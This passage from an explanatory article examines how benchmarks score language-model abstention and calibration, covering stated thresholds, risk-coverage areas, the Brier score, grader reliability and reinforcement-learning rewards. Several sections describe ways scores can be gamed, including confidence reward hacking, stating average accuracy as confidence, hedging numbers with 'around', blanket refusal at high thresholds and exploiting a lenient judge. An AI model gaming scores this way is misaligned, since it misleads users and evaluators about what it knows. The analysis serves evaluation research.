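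They also changed the confidence signal directly. They compared questions on which Gemma had been more or less confident, extracted the pattern of internal activity that went with confidence, and added it while the model was answering. Strengthening the high-confidence pattern made Gemma abstain less, and reversing it made the model abstain more. This is good evidence that confidence influences the decision. They left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it declined only 4% of the questions, so the results describe models that were already willing to abstain.

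In the last part of the study, the models had to choose an answer, rate their confidence in it, and give the answer only if the rating was above a threshold stated in the prompt. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that models use their confidence to follow such instructions. Moon points out that the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but that the confidence level at which they switched from abstaining to answering did not match the stated threshold. At a threshold of 10%, GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions.

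A model given a 10% threshold should never abstain on a test with four options, because even a random guess is right 25% of the time. The penalty for a wrong answer at that threshold is a ninth of a point, so random guessing gains about 0.17 points per question on average. GPT-4o declined 47 questions per hundred, giving up about eight points that it could have expected from random guessing. A model can therefore use its confidence to choose which questions to decline and still decline far too many.

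Other research has varied the penalty instead of the threshold. Kalai and colleagues credit Wu and colleagues (2025) with an early version of the idea, in which multiple-choice prompts stated what right and wrong answers were worth. According to Moon, leading models in that study refused more often as the penalty grew, but not often enough to maximize their score. The models made better choices when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. That fits Moon's finding that some models apply a threshold better when there is no question to answer.

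RiskEval, a 2026 test by Wang and colleagues, produced a less favourable result. Moon reports that the models abstained at almost the same rate as the stated penalty changed, but that scores improved when the researchers applied the threshold afterwards, using the confidence the models had expressed in words. As in Moon's own experiment, the models had useful information about their chances of being right but didn't make full use of it when deciding whether to answer.

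The size of the stakes may matter less than whether the prompt encourages abstaining. According to Moon, *I-CALM* found that models responded far more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors. A model that maximized its score would treat the two alike whenever they implied the same break-even confidence. Kim and Jung (2026) similarly found that, on multiple-choice questions with no valid option, an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty.

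Moon's small models hardly changed their behavior when the reward for abstaining was larger, which may seem to contradict *I-CALM*. Moon suggests that the presence of a reward mattered more than its size. If so, a prompt that offers 50% credit for abstaining could have nearly the same effect as one that offers 90%, even though a model whose confidence is between 50% and 90% should answer under the first prompt and abstain under the second.

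### What to report besides the abstention rate

The invented model shows how little an abstention rate reveals. Here are four ways it could respond to stated thresholds of 50% and 90%, with net scores per hundred questions:

| Behaviour | Abstains at 50% | Abstains at 90% | Net score at 50% | Net score at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the threshold | 50% | 70% | 35 | 15 |
| Declines as many questions, chosen at random | 50% | 70% | 3.5 | −109.5 |
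| Answers above 50% confidence whatever the prompt states | 50% | 50% | 35 | −25 |
| Answers everything at 50%, refuses everything at 90% | 0% | 100% | 7 | 0 |

Random refusal produces the same abstention rates as following the threshold, so evaluators also need to publish right and wrong answers at each threshold. The last behaviour, refusing whenever a prompt mentions a high threshold, shows the largest response to the threshold but involves no estimate of confidence. A developer could train a model to do this. In the test by Kalai and colleagues, such a model would have scored zero at 75% and 90%, higher than all four leading models.

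Testing several thresholds between 50% and 90% would expose an abrupt switch of this kind. The evaluator should ask the model the same questions in the same words each time, and report how often it declines a question at one threshold but answers it at a higher one. Running the same prompt without the threshold would show how much of the abstention comes from the invitation to abstain.

It also matters which questions a model stops answering when the threshold rises. *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026), a study of models that work with images and video, measures this with two prompts. The first gives three points for a right answer and deducts one for a wrong answer, so the model should answer when its confidence is above 25%. The second gives one point and deducts four, which raises the threshold to 80%. The study takes the questions a model answered under the first prompt and compares its accuracy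 on those it still answered under the second with its accuracy on those it dropped.

The invented model would answer 700 questions under the first prompt and 300 under the second. It would have been right on 95% of the 300 it kept and 55% of the 400 it dropped, a gap of 40 points. Dropping 400 at random would give a gap of about zero. Unlike the net score, the gap doesn't penalize a model for answering too many or too few questions, so a leaderboard needs to report both.

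A model can also get a low net score because it lacks knowledge, rather than because it makes poor decisions about when to answer. Moon therefore has each model answer every question under a prompt that forbids abstaining. These answers show how often the model abstained when it could have answered correctly, as do the best guesses that *I-CALM* asks for after each abstention.

Finally, evaluators should report a run with no scoring rule in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that behaves well under a stated one may not do so in ordinary use. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of SimpleQA questions without a rule and 1.5% when told to guess, so the second figure alone would not show how often it declines without instructions.

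## Scores taken over many thresholds

A score at a stated threshold of 75% suits people who want answers only when a model is at least 75% sure, but it is little help to someone who would accept 50% or who needs 99%. An evaluator can cover all of these users by asking the model for an answer and a confidence on every question, then working out which answers meet each threshold.

### Risk-coverage curves

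Researchers who study classifiers that may decline to classify plot such results as a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the attempt rate. Risk is the share of attempted questions that the model gets wrong, or 1 minus accuracy given an attempt. To draw the curve, the evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident and works down the list, recalculating the risk as each answer raises the attempt rate. The invented model's curve passes through these points:

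| Attempt rate | Risk, most confident answers first | Risk, answers in random order |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 46.5% |
| 50% | 15% | 46.5% |
| 70% | 27.9% | 46.5% |
| 100% | 46.5% | 46.5% |

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the method to image recognition. They preferred it to a fixed penalty because penalties are often hard to set, as with a self-driving car that hands control back to its driver. In one comparison, they ranked answers from the same kind of network by two measures of confidence. When the network answered 60% of the questions in ImageNet, a large image-recognition test, it got 10% of those answers wrong under one measure and more than 20% under the other. Accuracy on the full test would not have shown this difference.

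### Comparing models at the same attempt rate

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first makes far fewer errors but also gives far fewer right answers. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing what to answer, because the second might also be right 99% of the time if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers. The paper therefore compares models at matched coverage, which means adjusting one model's threshold until both attempt the same share of questions.

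*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models that moderate online content, gives the risk for six models that each answer half the items. It compares answering a random half with answering the half on which the model is most confident:

| Model | Risk, random half | Risk, most confident half |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 8.4% |
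| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 33.2% |

Qwen2.5-7B makes more errors than Gemma-2-9B overall but matches it on the half of the questions each model is most confident about, so Qwen's confidence seems to separate right answers from wrong ones better. Part of this apparent advantage comes from pooling several benchmarks, which lets a model lower its risk by abstaining on the harder ones altogether. When each model has to answer half of every benchmark, Gemma's average risk is 7.4% and Qwen's is 9.7%.

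No one has made this comparison for the leaders on AA-Omniscience. Claude Fable 5.1 would have to drop about 27 answers per hundred questions to match Gemini 4 Carbon's attempt rate, and about 17 of those 27 would have to be wrong for it to match Gemini's risk. The published totals don't include Claude's confidence in each answer, so outsiders can't check whether that many of the dropped answers would be wrong.

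The evaluator still has to choose the attempt rate, and the choice can decide the winner if two curves cross. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of models that check scientific claims, reports risk at attempt rates of 80% and 90%. Those rates suit a service that has to answer most requests, but not one that can pass half of them to a human expert.

### The area under the curve

In *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) average the risk over all attempt rates to avoid choosing one. This average is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better. The invented model's AURC is 19.6%, and it would be 46.5% if the model's confidence were unrelated to whether it was right. Even if the model were more confident in every right answer than in every wrong one, its AURC would be 13%, because high attempt rates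 include wrong answers. Geifman and colleagues subtract this minimum to get the excess AURC.

The area gives a lot of weight to a few confident mistakes. An error at the top of the list counts towards the risk at every attempt rate, even the lowest, where there are only a handful of answers. With 1,000 questions, an error in first place adds nearly eleven times as much to the area as one in 500th place. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* shows that this can reverse a ranking. In a test on small photographs, one method was more accurate than another and ordered its answers better, yet had the worse AURC. Four confident errors out of 446 caused much of this, and the images behind such errors were ambiguous or had wrong labels. A question-answering benchmark with mistakes in its answer key would have the same problem.

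To fix this, that study divides the wrong answers at each attempt rate by all questions instead of by attempted ones. It then averages the error rate, w, so an error in first place counts only twice as much as one in 500th. The result, AUGRC (area under the generalized risk-coverage curve), equals half the chance that, of two questions picked at random, the model gets both wrong, or gets one wrong and is more confident in that answer than in its correct answer to the other. For the invented model, AUGRC is 13.7%. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 confidence measures on five of six datasets. An earlier area measure based on the F-score is worse, because it starts to fall as accuracy rises above about 56%.

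Both areas assume that the model answers every question. Suppose the invented model declines all but its 300 best questions before stating any confidence, and the evaluator draws the curve from the remaining replies. Its AURC falls from 19.6% to 5%. Accuracy given an attempt has the same flaw. A leaderboard that uses either area must require an answer to every question or count a refusal as an answer with the lowest confidence.

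Both areas depend only on the order of the confidences, not their size. If the invented model halved every confidence it stated, both areas would stay the same, but a user who applied a 50% threshold would never see an answer.

### From random thresholds to the Brier score

A score that does depend on the size follows from the scale on which a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t. Suppose the evaluator draws t at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and the model answers whenever its confidence q is above t. Let y be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Thresholds below q earn y and thresholds above q earn t, so the average payoff is

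∫₀^q y dt + ∫_q^1 t dt = yq + (1 − q²)/2.

Because y is either 0 or 1, y² equals y, and the payoff can also take the form

½ [1 + y − (q − y)²].

The last term is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The payoff therefore combines a reward for being right with a penalty for confidence that doesn't match the outcome. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same formula, up to scaling, while designing a training reward.

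If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected payoff is pq + (1 − q²)/2. This is highest at q = p, and any other stated confidence loses (p − q)²/2. A scoring rule that makes honesty the best policy in this way is called proper. At q = p the expected payoff is (1 + p²)/2, so a calibrated model never expects less than the 0.5 it would earn by refusing everything. The invented model's results are:

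| Behaviour | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Follows t | 0.702 |
| Ignores t, answers above 50% confidence | 0.675 |
| Ignores t, answers above 30% confidence | 0.655 |
| Ignores t, answers above 90% confidence | 0.635 |
| Answers everything | 0.535 |
| Refuses everything | 0.500 |

The model gains almost nothing by answering only a handful of questions. If it reported its actual confidence of 95% on ten questions and zero on the other 990, it would score less than 0.505. Halving every confidence would lower its score by about 0.05, although the areas wouldn't change.

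Without the part of the payoff that rewards correct answers, which is easy to leave out, the Brier score can be gamed. Suppose a model gives one option on a four-option question a 70% chance of being correct and the others 10% each. If it picks the likely option and states 70%, its expected Brier score is 0.21. If it picks an unlikely option and states 10%, its expected score improves to 0.09 (lower is better), even though the answer is probably wrong. The full payoff removes this incentive because its expected value is higher for the likely option (0.745) than for an unlikely one (0.505).

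Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this trick confidence reward hacking. They prove that adding one point for a right answer removes the incentive if the Brier score has a weight of at most 1. With a weight of 2, an honest answer given at 25% confidence earns an expected −0.125, while a deliberately wrong answer given at 0% confidence earns zero.

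### ConfidenceBench

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) used the Brier score to rank 15 models. The benchmark has 200 private four-option questions, 50 each on spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, recalling a particular word from a well-known text, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain Madrid kiosk on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100% with each answer. Guessing at random and stating 25% gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

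The table shows the eight models that never refused, a human volunteer and the random guesser. The last column applies the payoff formula to the published Brier scores and accuracies:

| | Brier score | Accuracy | Calibration error | Payoff over all t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.86 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.80 |
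| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.76 |
| Random guesser | 0.188 | 25% | about 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.59 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first, but its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview disappears with rounding and is much smaller than the variation between runs. Gemini moves ahead if right answers are also counted. GPT-5 scored 0.117 at its standard reasoning setting, 0.121 at high and 0.141 at low. The evaluation included none of the current leaders on AA-Omniscience.

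Five of the 15 models had worse Brier scores than the random guesser. ffrench-Constant and colleagues read this as a sign of poor calibration. They are plainly right about Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was often 80% to 100% sure of wrong answers. But its worse Brier score doesn't mean users would be better off with random guesses. Flash-Lite gets more than twice as many questions right as the guesser, and its payoff over all thresholds is higher.

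In the same comparison, the benchmark treats a refusal as a random answer at 25% confidence, because excluding refusals would inflate the scores of models that decline the hard questions. A model that refused all 200 questions would therefore score about 0.1875 and rank ahead of five real models. On the payoff scale, it would score 0.5 and rank behind all eight models in the table.

The benchmark is small, and one person wrote all the questions. The human result comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The supposedly unknowable questions may be easier than intended. Some models answered them correctly far more than a quarter of the time while stating 25% confidence, whereas the volunteer got 28% right.

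### Why calibration error alone is easy to game

The table reports calibration error, which differs from the Brier score. To compute it, the evaluator sorts answers into ten bins by stated confidence (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, so a perfect score is zero.

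A developer can bring the calibration error close to zero by having the model report its average accuracy as its confidence on every question. If the invented model reports 53.5% each time, all 1,000 answers fall into one bin, where the average confidence and the expected accuracy are both 53.5%, so the error is zero apart from chance. These confidences are useless for deciding which questions to answer, because any threshold lets through either everything or nothing. The model's Brier score rises from 0.131 to 0.249, and its payoff over all thresholds drops from 0.702 to 0.643.

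If Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview stated 83% confidence on every ConfidenceBench question, its calibration error would fall from 0.086 to about 0.02, better than anyone's in the published results, but its Brier score would worsen from 0.103 to 0.143. The developer would need to know the model's approximate accuracy on similar questions, which a practice set would show. The random guesser doesn't need a practice set, and by stating 25% on every question it gets a lower calibration error than every model and the volunteer.

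### What it costs to use many thresholds

Asking a model to state its confidence with each answer takes little extra compute, but the stated confidence is often too high, as it was on SimpleQA. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) instead sample many replies to each question, group them by meaning, and use the share of the most common answer as the confidence. For most of the combinations of model and benchmark they tried, this gave a lower calibration error than asking the model, as long as they measured the share on a fresh batch of replies. The share was too high when they measured it on the same batch they had used to find the most common answer. The method multiplies the compute needed for a run, and because it measures agreement, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time appears certain.

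The payoff formula also assumes that something compares the model's stated confidence q with t, and models often fail to do this themselves. A good score then describes the model together with an outside program that withholds its low-confidence answers. That is fair if the product includes such a program, but misleading if users talk to the model directly. To test the model's own decisions, the evaluator has to run the benchmark several times instead of once, stating a different threshold in the prompt each time. Five runs may be enough. With thresholds of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the invented model would average 0.699 if it followed them, very close to the 0.702 for all thresholds.

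A score taken over every threshold still depends on a judgement about how much harm an error does, because someone has to decide how much each threshold counts. As *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) recounts, Shuford and colleagues in 1966 and Schervish in 1989 showed that practically every proper scoring rule is a weighted average over thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score weights each threshold t in proportion to 1 / (t(1 − t)), so thresholds near 0 and 1 count most (*Every pooling rule has its world*, 2026). *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) finds no obvious reason to prefer one proper scoring rule to another. AURC also involves a choice, since it weights every attempt rate equally, and the model's own confidences determine which thresholds those rates correspond to.

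Even when all thresholds have equal weight, the penalty for a confident error depends on the scoring scale. If the evaluator averages the net score over the thresholds, a right answer given with confidence q earns q and a wrong one earns q + ln(1 − q). At 99% confidence, a right answer gains 0.99 points over refusing and a wrong one loses 3.6, so the net score penalizes a confident error nearly four times as much as it rewards a confident right answer. On the scale with credit for abstaining, averaged over the same thresholds, the gain and the loss are both about half a point.

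Changing the range of thresholds can reorder the policies as well. The invented model earns these averages when t is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and when it always lies above 50%:

| Behaviour | t from 0% to 100% | t from 50% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Follows t | 0.702 | 0.819 |
| Answers above 90% confidence | 0.635 | 0.810 |
| Answers above 50% confidence | 0.675 | 0.800 |
| Answers above 30% confidence | 0.655 | 0.730 |
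| Answers everything | 0.535 | 0.535 |
| Refuses everything | 0.500 | 0.750 |

Following t scores best in both columns, as it must for any weights. But with the higher range, refusing everything moves from last place to fourth, ahead of a policy that gives 505 right answers and 195 wrong ones. An evaluator whose users include both pub-quiz players and doctors might want the wider range, while one whose users are all doctors would have good reason to leave out the low thresholds.

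## How the prompt and the grader decide what counts as abstaining

All the scores so far are calculated from counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. These counts depend on the instructions the model receives with each question and the instructions the grader uses to sort the replies. Changing either can move a score by more than the gap between two leading models, even though the model is the same.

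### One set of questions, several prompts

Haas and colleagues tested models on SimpleQA Verified by giving them only the questions, with standard settings and no tools. Since 27 August 2026, Epoch AI has run the benchmark with a few extra lines after each question, beginning "This is a guessing game, not a test." In these lines, Epoch tells the model that a wrong answer carries no penalty and asks for its single best guess. Epoch chose the wording after trying nine instructions, and the bare question, on 12 models.

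When the prompt contained only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Haiku's accuracy therefore couldn't exceed 18%, however many answers it knew. Across the models that Epoch reran, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%. With so few abstentions, it hardly matters whether Epoch reports accuracy or the F-score, since a model that gets 50% right and declines 1% has an F-score of 50.3%.

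The AA-Omniscience prompt instead encourages abstention, since it ranks admitting ignorance above a wrong answer. It also asks for just the answer, without an explanation. Jackson and colleagues describe the prompt as an instruction to answer only if confident, but it doesn't mention confidence.

Suppose the invented model answers when its confidence is above 30% if it is given only the question, when its confidence is above 50% if the prompt says that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, and always if the prompt asks for a guess. On the same 1,000 questions, it would get an F-score of 59.4% under Google's protocol, a Net Score of 35 under Artificial Analysis's, and an accuracy of 53.5% under Epoch's.

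Smaller changes of wording matter too. Moon tried several instructions on the 12 small checkpoints, and they abstained at these average rates:

| Instruction | Abstention rate |
|---|---|
| Abstain below 75%, original wording | 20% |
| The same threshold, stated as point penalties | 24% |
| The same threshold, with points for replying "I don't know" | 35% |
| "Only answer if you are more than 75% sure" | 10% |
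| Original wording, plus a request for a few words | 9% |
| Say "I don't know" if you don't know, no threshold | 55% |

The first five instructions set the same threshold, but the rates range from 9% to 35%. Asking for a short reply lowered abstention, while allowing the model to admit ignorance raised it. The AA-Omniscience prompt does both, so nobody can tell from its wording how cautious it makes a given model.

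Epoch's accuracy figures from after the change are comparable with each other, and Epoch has retired the older ones. They are close to Google's only for models that rarely decline the bare question. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, guessing on the 2% it had declined could add at most two points, unless the new prompt also changed its other answers. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the two protocols could give very different results. Net Scores from AA-Omniscience are comparable only within one version of the questions, and preferably under one grader. A reader can't convert them into SimpleQA scores, because both the questions and the prompts differ.

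### Hedged and vague answers

Under the rules in OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), a hedge doesn't save a wrong answer, but the other two benchmarks are more lenient. If a grader follows the written rules, it should give these grades:

| Reply | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified | AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, with some doubt | Correct | Correct | Not attempted, if the reply admits ignorance |
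| One wrong answer, offered as a possibility | Incorrect | Incorrect | Not attempted, if the reply admits ignorance |
| A right and a wrong candidate, no choice between them | Incorrect | Not attempted | Not attempted, if the reply admits ignorance |

The AA-Omniscience column is based on an example in the grader's prompt. The question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, and the answer is Carl Ginet. The model replies that it isn't aware of who proposed it, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The prompt tells the grader to mark this as not attempted because the reply admits ignorance.

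A model that added such a disclaimer to every doubtful guess would avoid penalties for the wrong guesses but give up the points for the right ones, so its Net Score would be the same as if it had declined. The hallucination rate is more misleading here, because it doesn't count wrong names that the user may read. Even so, a user who gets two names and a clear warning may be better off than one who gets no names.

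A grading rule is easier to exploit when it removes the penalty for an error but keeps the credit for a right answer. SimpleQA Verified has such a rule for numbers. If the reference answer is 120,000, with anything from 118,000 to 122,000 accepted, the grader should mark "100k" as incorrect but "around 100k" as not attempted, because the vague figure neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. "Around 119k" would presumably still be marked correct, since it falls in the range. A developer could therefore raise a model's score by training it to put "around" before every number.

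The answer is a number for 19% of the questions. If the invented model answers everything and 19% of its 465 errors are on those questions, about 88 errors would become abstentions. Its F-score would rise from 53.5% to 56.0% with no more correct answers. Haas and colleagues don't report any model doing this, and a grader might not apply the rule so literally.

The rule for answers with several candidates works better. It is meant to stop models from listing guesses in the hope that one is right, and such a list earns no credit. But the rules for incomplete answers let a model avoid being marked wrong by admitting uncertainty. When asked to name Barack Obama's two daughters, a model that replies only "Malia" is marked incorrect, but one that adds that it isn't sure of the other name is marked as not attempting the question.

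### Answers at the wrong level of detail

AA-Omniscience gives a partial grade, which scores zero, to replies that are either too precise or not precise enough. A model that is sure of the whole number but not the decimal can therefore round its answer to avoid the risk of losing a point. Rounding scores the same as "I don't know", but on average it scores better than guessing the decimal with less than a 50% chance of being right.

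The examples in the grader's prompt make it hard to predict how a slightly wrong number will be graded. In these examples, "100.2 million" counts as correct when the reference is "100 million", but "28.1 million" counts as only partly correct when the reference is 28. A height of 1.75 metres also counts as correct for a reference of 1.73, although the prompt requires numbers to be right to the last significant figure. A slightly wrong reply could therefore gain a point, score zero or lose a point, depending on which example the grader follows.

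Jackson and colleagues don't publish the number of partial answers, but their other figures can be used to estimate it for one model. If Claude 4.5 Haiku was the model with the lowest attempt rate, about 4% of its replies were partial answers. Its Net Score of about −6 would have been −2 if the grader had counted them as correct, and −10 if it had counted them as incorrect.

### Empty, unfinished and blocked replies

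The AA-Omniscience grader counts an empty reply as not attempted. This is reasonable if the score measures harm to users, since an empty reply misleads nobody. But the reply may be empty because the model reached its output length limit or a safety filter blocked its answer, rather than because the model abstained.

In Moon's study, an early SmolLM3 checkpoint, from before the 12 in the main comparison, hit the limit of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) in 99% of its replies at a threshold of 75%. The grader counted most of the replies as abstentions. The checkpoint scored a net 16 per hundred questions, while the next SmolLM3 checkpoint scored −108. Moon attributes the positive score to the unfinished replies. The checkpoint abstained almost equally often at thresholds of 50% and 90%, so it wasn't following the rule.

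The treatment of unfinished replies also matters for models that finish most of their answers. These are net scores per hundred questions at a threshold of 75%:

| Model | Unfinished replies | Score if they are abstentions | Score if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 11% | −14 | −48 |
| OLMo 3 Think | 17% | −43 | −94 |
| SmolLM3, first main stage | 8% | −98 | −123 |

OLMo 3 Think reasons at length before it answers, and Moon allowed it 4,096 tokens. If a model reasons longest about the questions it finds hardest, a tight limit mostly removes answers that were likely to be wrong. A developer who can choose the limit could use it as a crude way to make the model abstain. Moon's results don't show anyone doing so, because Moon, not the models' developers, set the limits.

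Blocked replies are harder to trace. On the September 2026 leaderboard for the benchmark by Jackson and colleagues, the label for Claude Fable 5.1 includes "Default Fallback" and the one for Claude Fable 5 includes "Opus 4.8 Fallback". The leaderboard doesn't explain these terms, but they suggest that a second model answers when the first one's reply is unavailable. If so, the score reflects both models, and a question that would have counted as an abstention can be marked right or wrong instead.

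### How reliable the graders are

SimpleQA's grader did well in the hand check by Wei and colleagues, but replies are harder to grade when models hedge or ramble. Moon's audit gives a better idea of how much the choice of grader matters. Moon labelled 300 replies without knowing which model had written them or how the graders had marked them. A separate Claude model labelled the same replies, and Moon settled the eight disagreements. Agreement with the final labels was:

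| Grader | 240 random replies | 60 disputed replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, the main grader | 97.1% | 86.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4% | 83.3% |
| Phrase matching | 83.8% | 10.0% |

The disputed replies are those on which Qwen3-30B and phrase matching disagreed. Phrase matching looks for words such as "I don't know" or "not sure" in the first sentence. If it finds none, it looks for the reference answer anywhere in the reply. It misses implicit abstentions, such as replies that discuss the question without answering it. At a threshold of 75%, the main grader classified 7.7% of replies as implicit abstentions and 12.7% as explicit ones. For OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, nearly every abstention was implicit.

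This difference can change a score substantially. At a threshold of 75%, the final OLMo 3 model has a net score of −23 points per hundred questions under the main grader and −54 under a second score, which identifies abstentions by matching phrases in the first sentence. Of the 30.9-point gap, 27.3 points come from how the two count abstentions. The rest arises because the second score uses the answers the model gave when it couldn't abstain. In 143 of 1,000 replies, the main grader counted an abstention where phrase matching counted an answer. The model got only 18% of those questions right when it had to answer, and each error subtracts three points at this threshold.

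Other graders have been checked less or have performed worse. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *TIAR* that the judge for AbstentionBench, which tests whether models decline to answer when they should, agreed with human annotators 82.3% of the time. The judge is a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Pan and colleagues also used it to reward a model during training, so the trained model could have learned to give replies that the judge wrongly accepts and then received credit for them in the evaluation.

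Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as their grader because it matched human grading better than GPT-5 and two open models did, but they don't report the rate of agreement. They repeated the evaluation ten times for some models, and the scores barely changed. However, a grader that misclassifies the same kind of reply every time would also give stable scores.

Artificial Analysis later changed its grader, with little effect on its Intelligence Index. This is only weak evidence that AA-Omniscience scores were also stable, because the hallucination rate made up at most 5% of the index at the time. A ten-point shift in that rate would have moved the index by at most half a point.

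For SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues looked for weaknesses in the grader's original instructions. They had the grader mark each reply ten times with its randomness turned up, then read the replies on which its marks varied most. Some gave nearly right numbers or right answers with extra detail. Others left it unclear whether the model had attempted the question. For example, when asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department (the reference answer is seven), one model replied that the show never gives the exact number.

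The revised instructions cover these cases in about 160 more words, and GPT-4.1 applies them. Haas and colleagues don't report how often the revised grader agrees with people. One of their changes was to add acceptable ranges to the numerical answers, which raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score on the same 1,073 questions from 56.5% to 58.4%. Under the old rules, the grader had rejected a figure of 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle because the reference answer was 2,111,578.

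Even a perfect grader depends on the answer key. OpenAI had a third person answer 1,000 of the original SimpleQA questions and estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the questions are faulty. Random mistakes by the grader or in the key tend to cancel out between models, but mistakes that depend on a model's style do not. If a grader mistook wrong answers for abstentions on three of every hundred questions because of the way one model phrases its doubts, that model would gain three points of Net Score, which is more than the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 on version 1.1.

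### What to publish with a score

A leaderboard should publish the full prompt, including any system message, and the limit on output length. If a second model can answer in place of the first, the leaderboard should name the second model and report how often it answered. It should also publish the grader's version, instructions, and rate of agreement with human labels. It should report a separate agreement rate for whether a reply counts as an attempt, because a grader that judges correctness well can still misclassify refusals.

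The raw counts should cover all the grades, including partial answers, and should split the abstentions by cause. Suppose 40 of the invented model's abstentions under the 50% policy are unfinished replies. Counting them as wrong would lower its Net Score from 35 to 31. With a penalty of three points per wrong answer, its score would fall from 20 to 8. Readers who have the counts can calculate both figures, and can do the same for blocked replies or hedged answers that name a wrong candidate.

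Outsiders also need some replies to inspect. Epoch lets readers open a run and see every question with the model's answer and the scoring details. A benchmark with private questions can't show them all, but it can publish the replies to a public sample. Artificial Analysis reports a correlation of 0.991 between scores on the public and private questions of AA-Omniscience version 1.1, across 86 models. Another group could therefore mark the public replies with a second grader, as Moon recommends for important comparisons, and check whether the ranking stays the same.

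## What happens when models are trained or tuned to these scores

A developer can also use one of these scores as a training target. In reinforcement learning, a model answers many questions, a program scores each reply, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of reply more likely. This can raise a net score because the model learns more right answers, gets better at recognising its wrong ones, or simply declines more often, and the score alone doesn't show which.

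### Rewarding right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025; not the SimpleQA team) trained two open models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They evaluated the models with a "truthfulness" score, which is a net score with a one-point penalty and so uses the same formula as the reward.

In each training step, the model writes several replies to the same question and a grader gives each one a reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Replies above the average become more likely, and the others less likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0. If one of eight replies is right, four are wrong and three are abstentions, the average is −0.375. An abstention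 is then above average, so the model learns to abstain more on such questions. With four right, one wrong and three abstentions, the average is 0.375 and the model learns to abstain less.

Abstaining therefore becomes more likely whenever wrong replies outnumber right ones, as the 50% break-even point implies. The first example shows that a group containing a right answer doesn't always discourage abstention, although Wei, Yang and colleagues say it does.

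They also trained versions with a two-way reward, 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. An abstention then earns no more than a wrong answer, and the models almost stopped abstaining. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents to consult:

| Documents | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
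| No | None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% | −4.4 |
| No | Two-way reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% | −14.5 |
| No | Three-way reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% | 22.4 |
| Yes | None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Yes | Two-way reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
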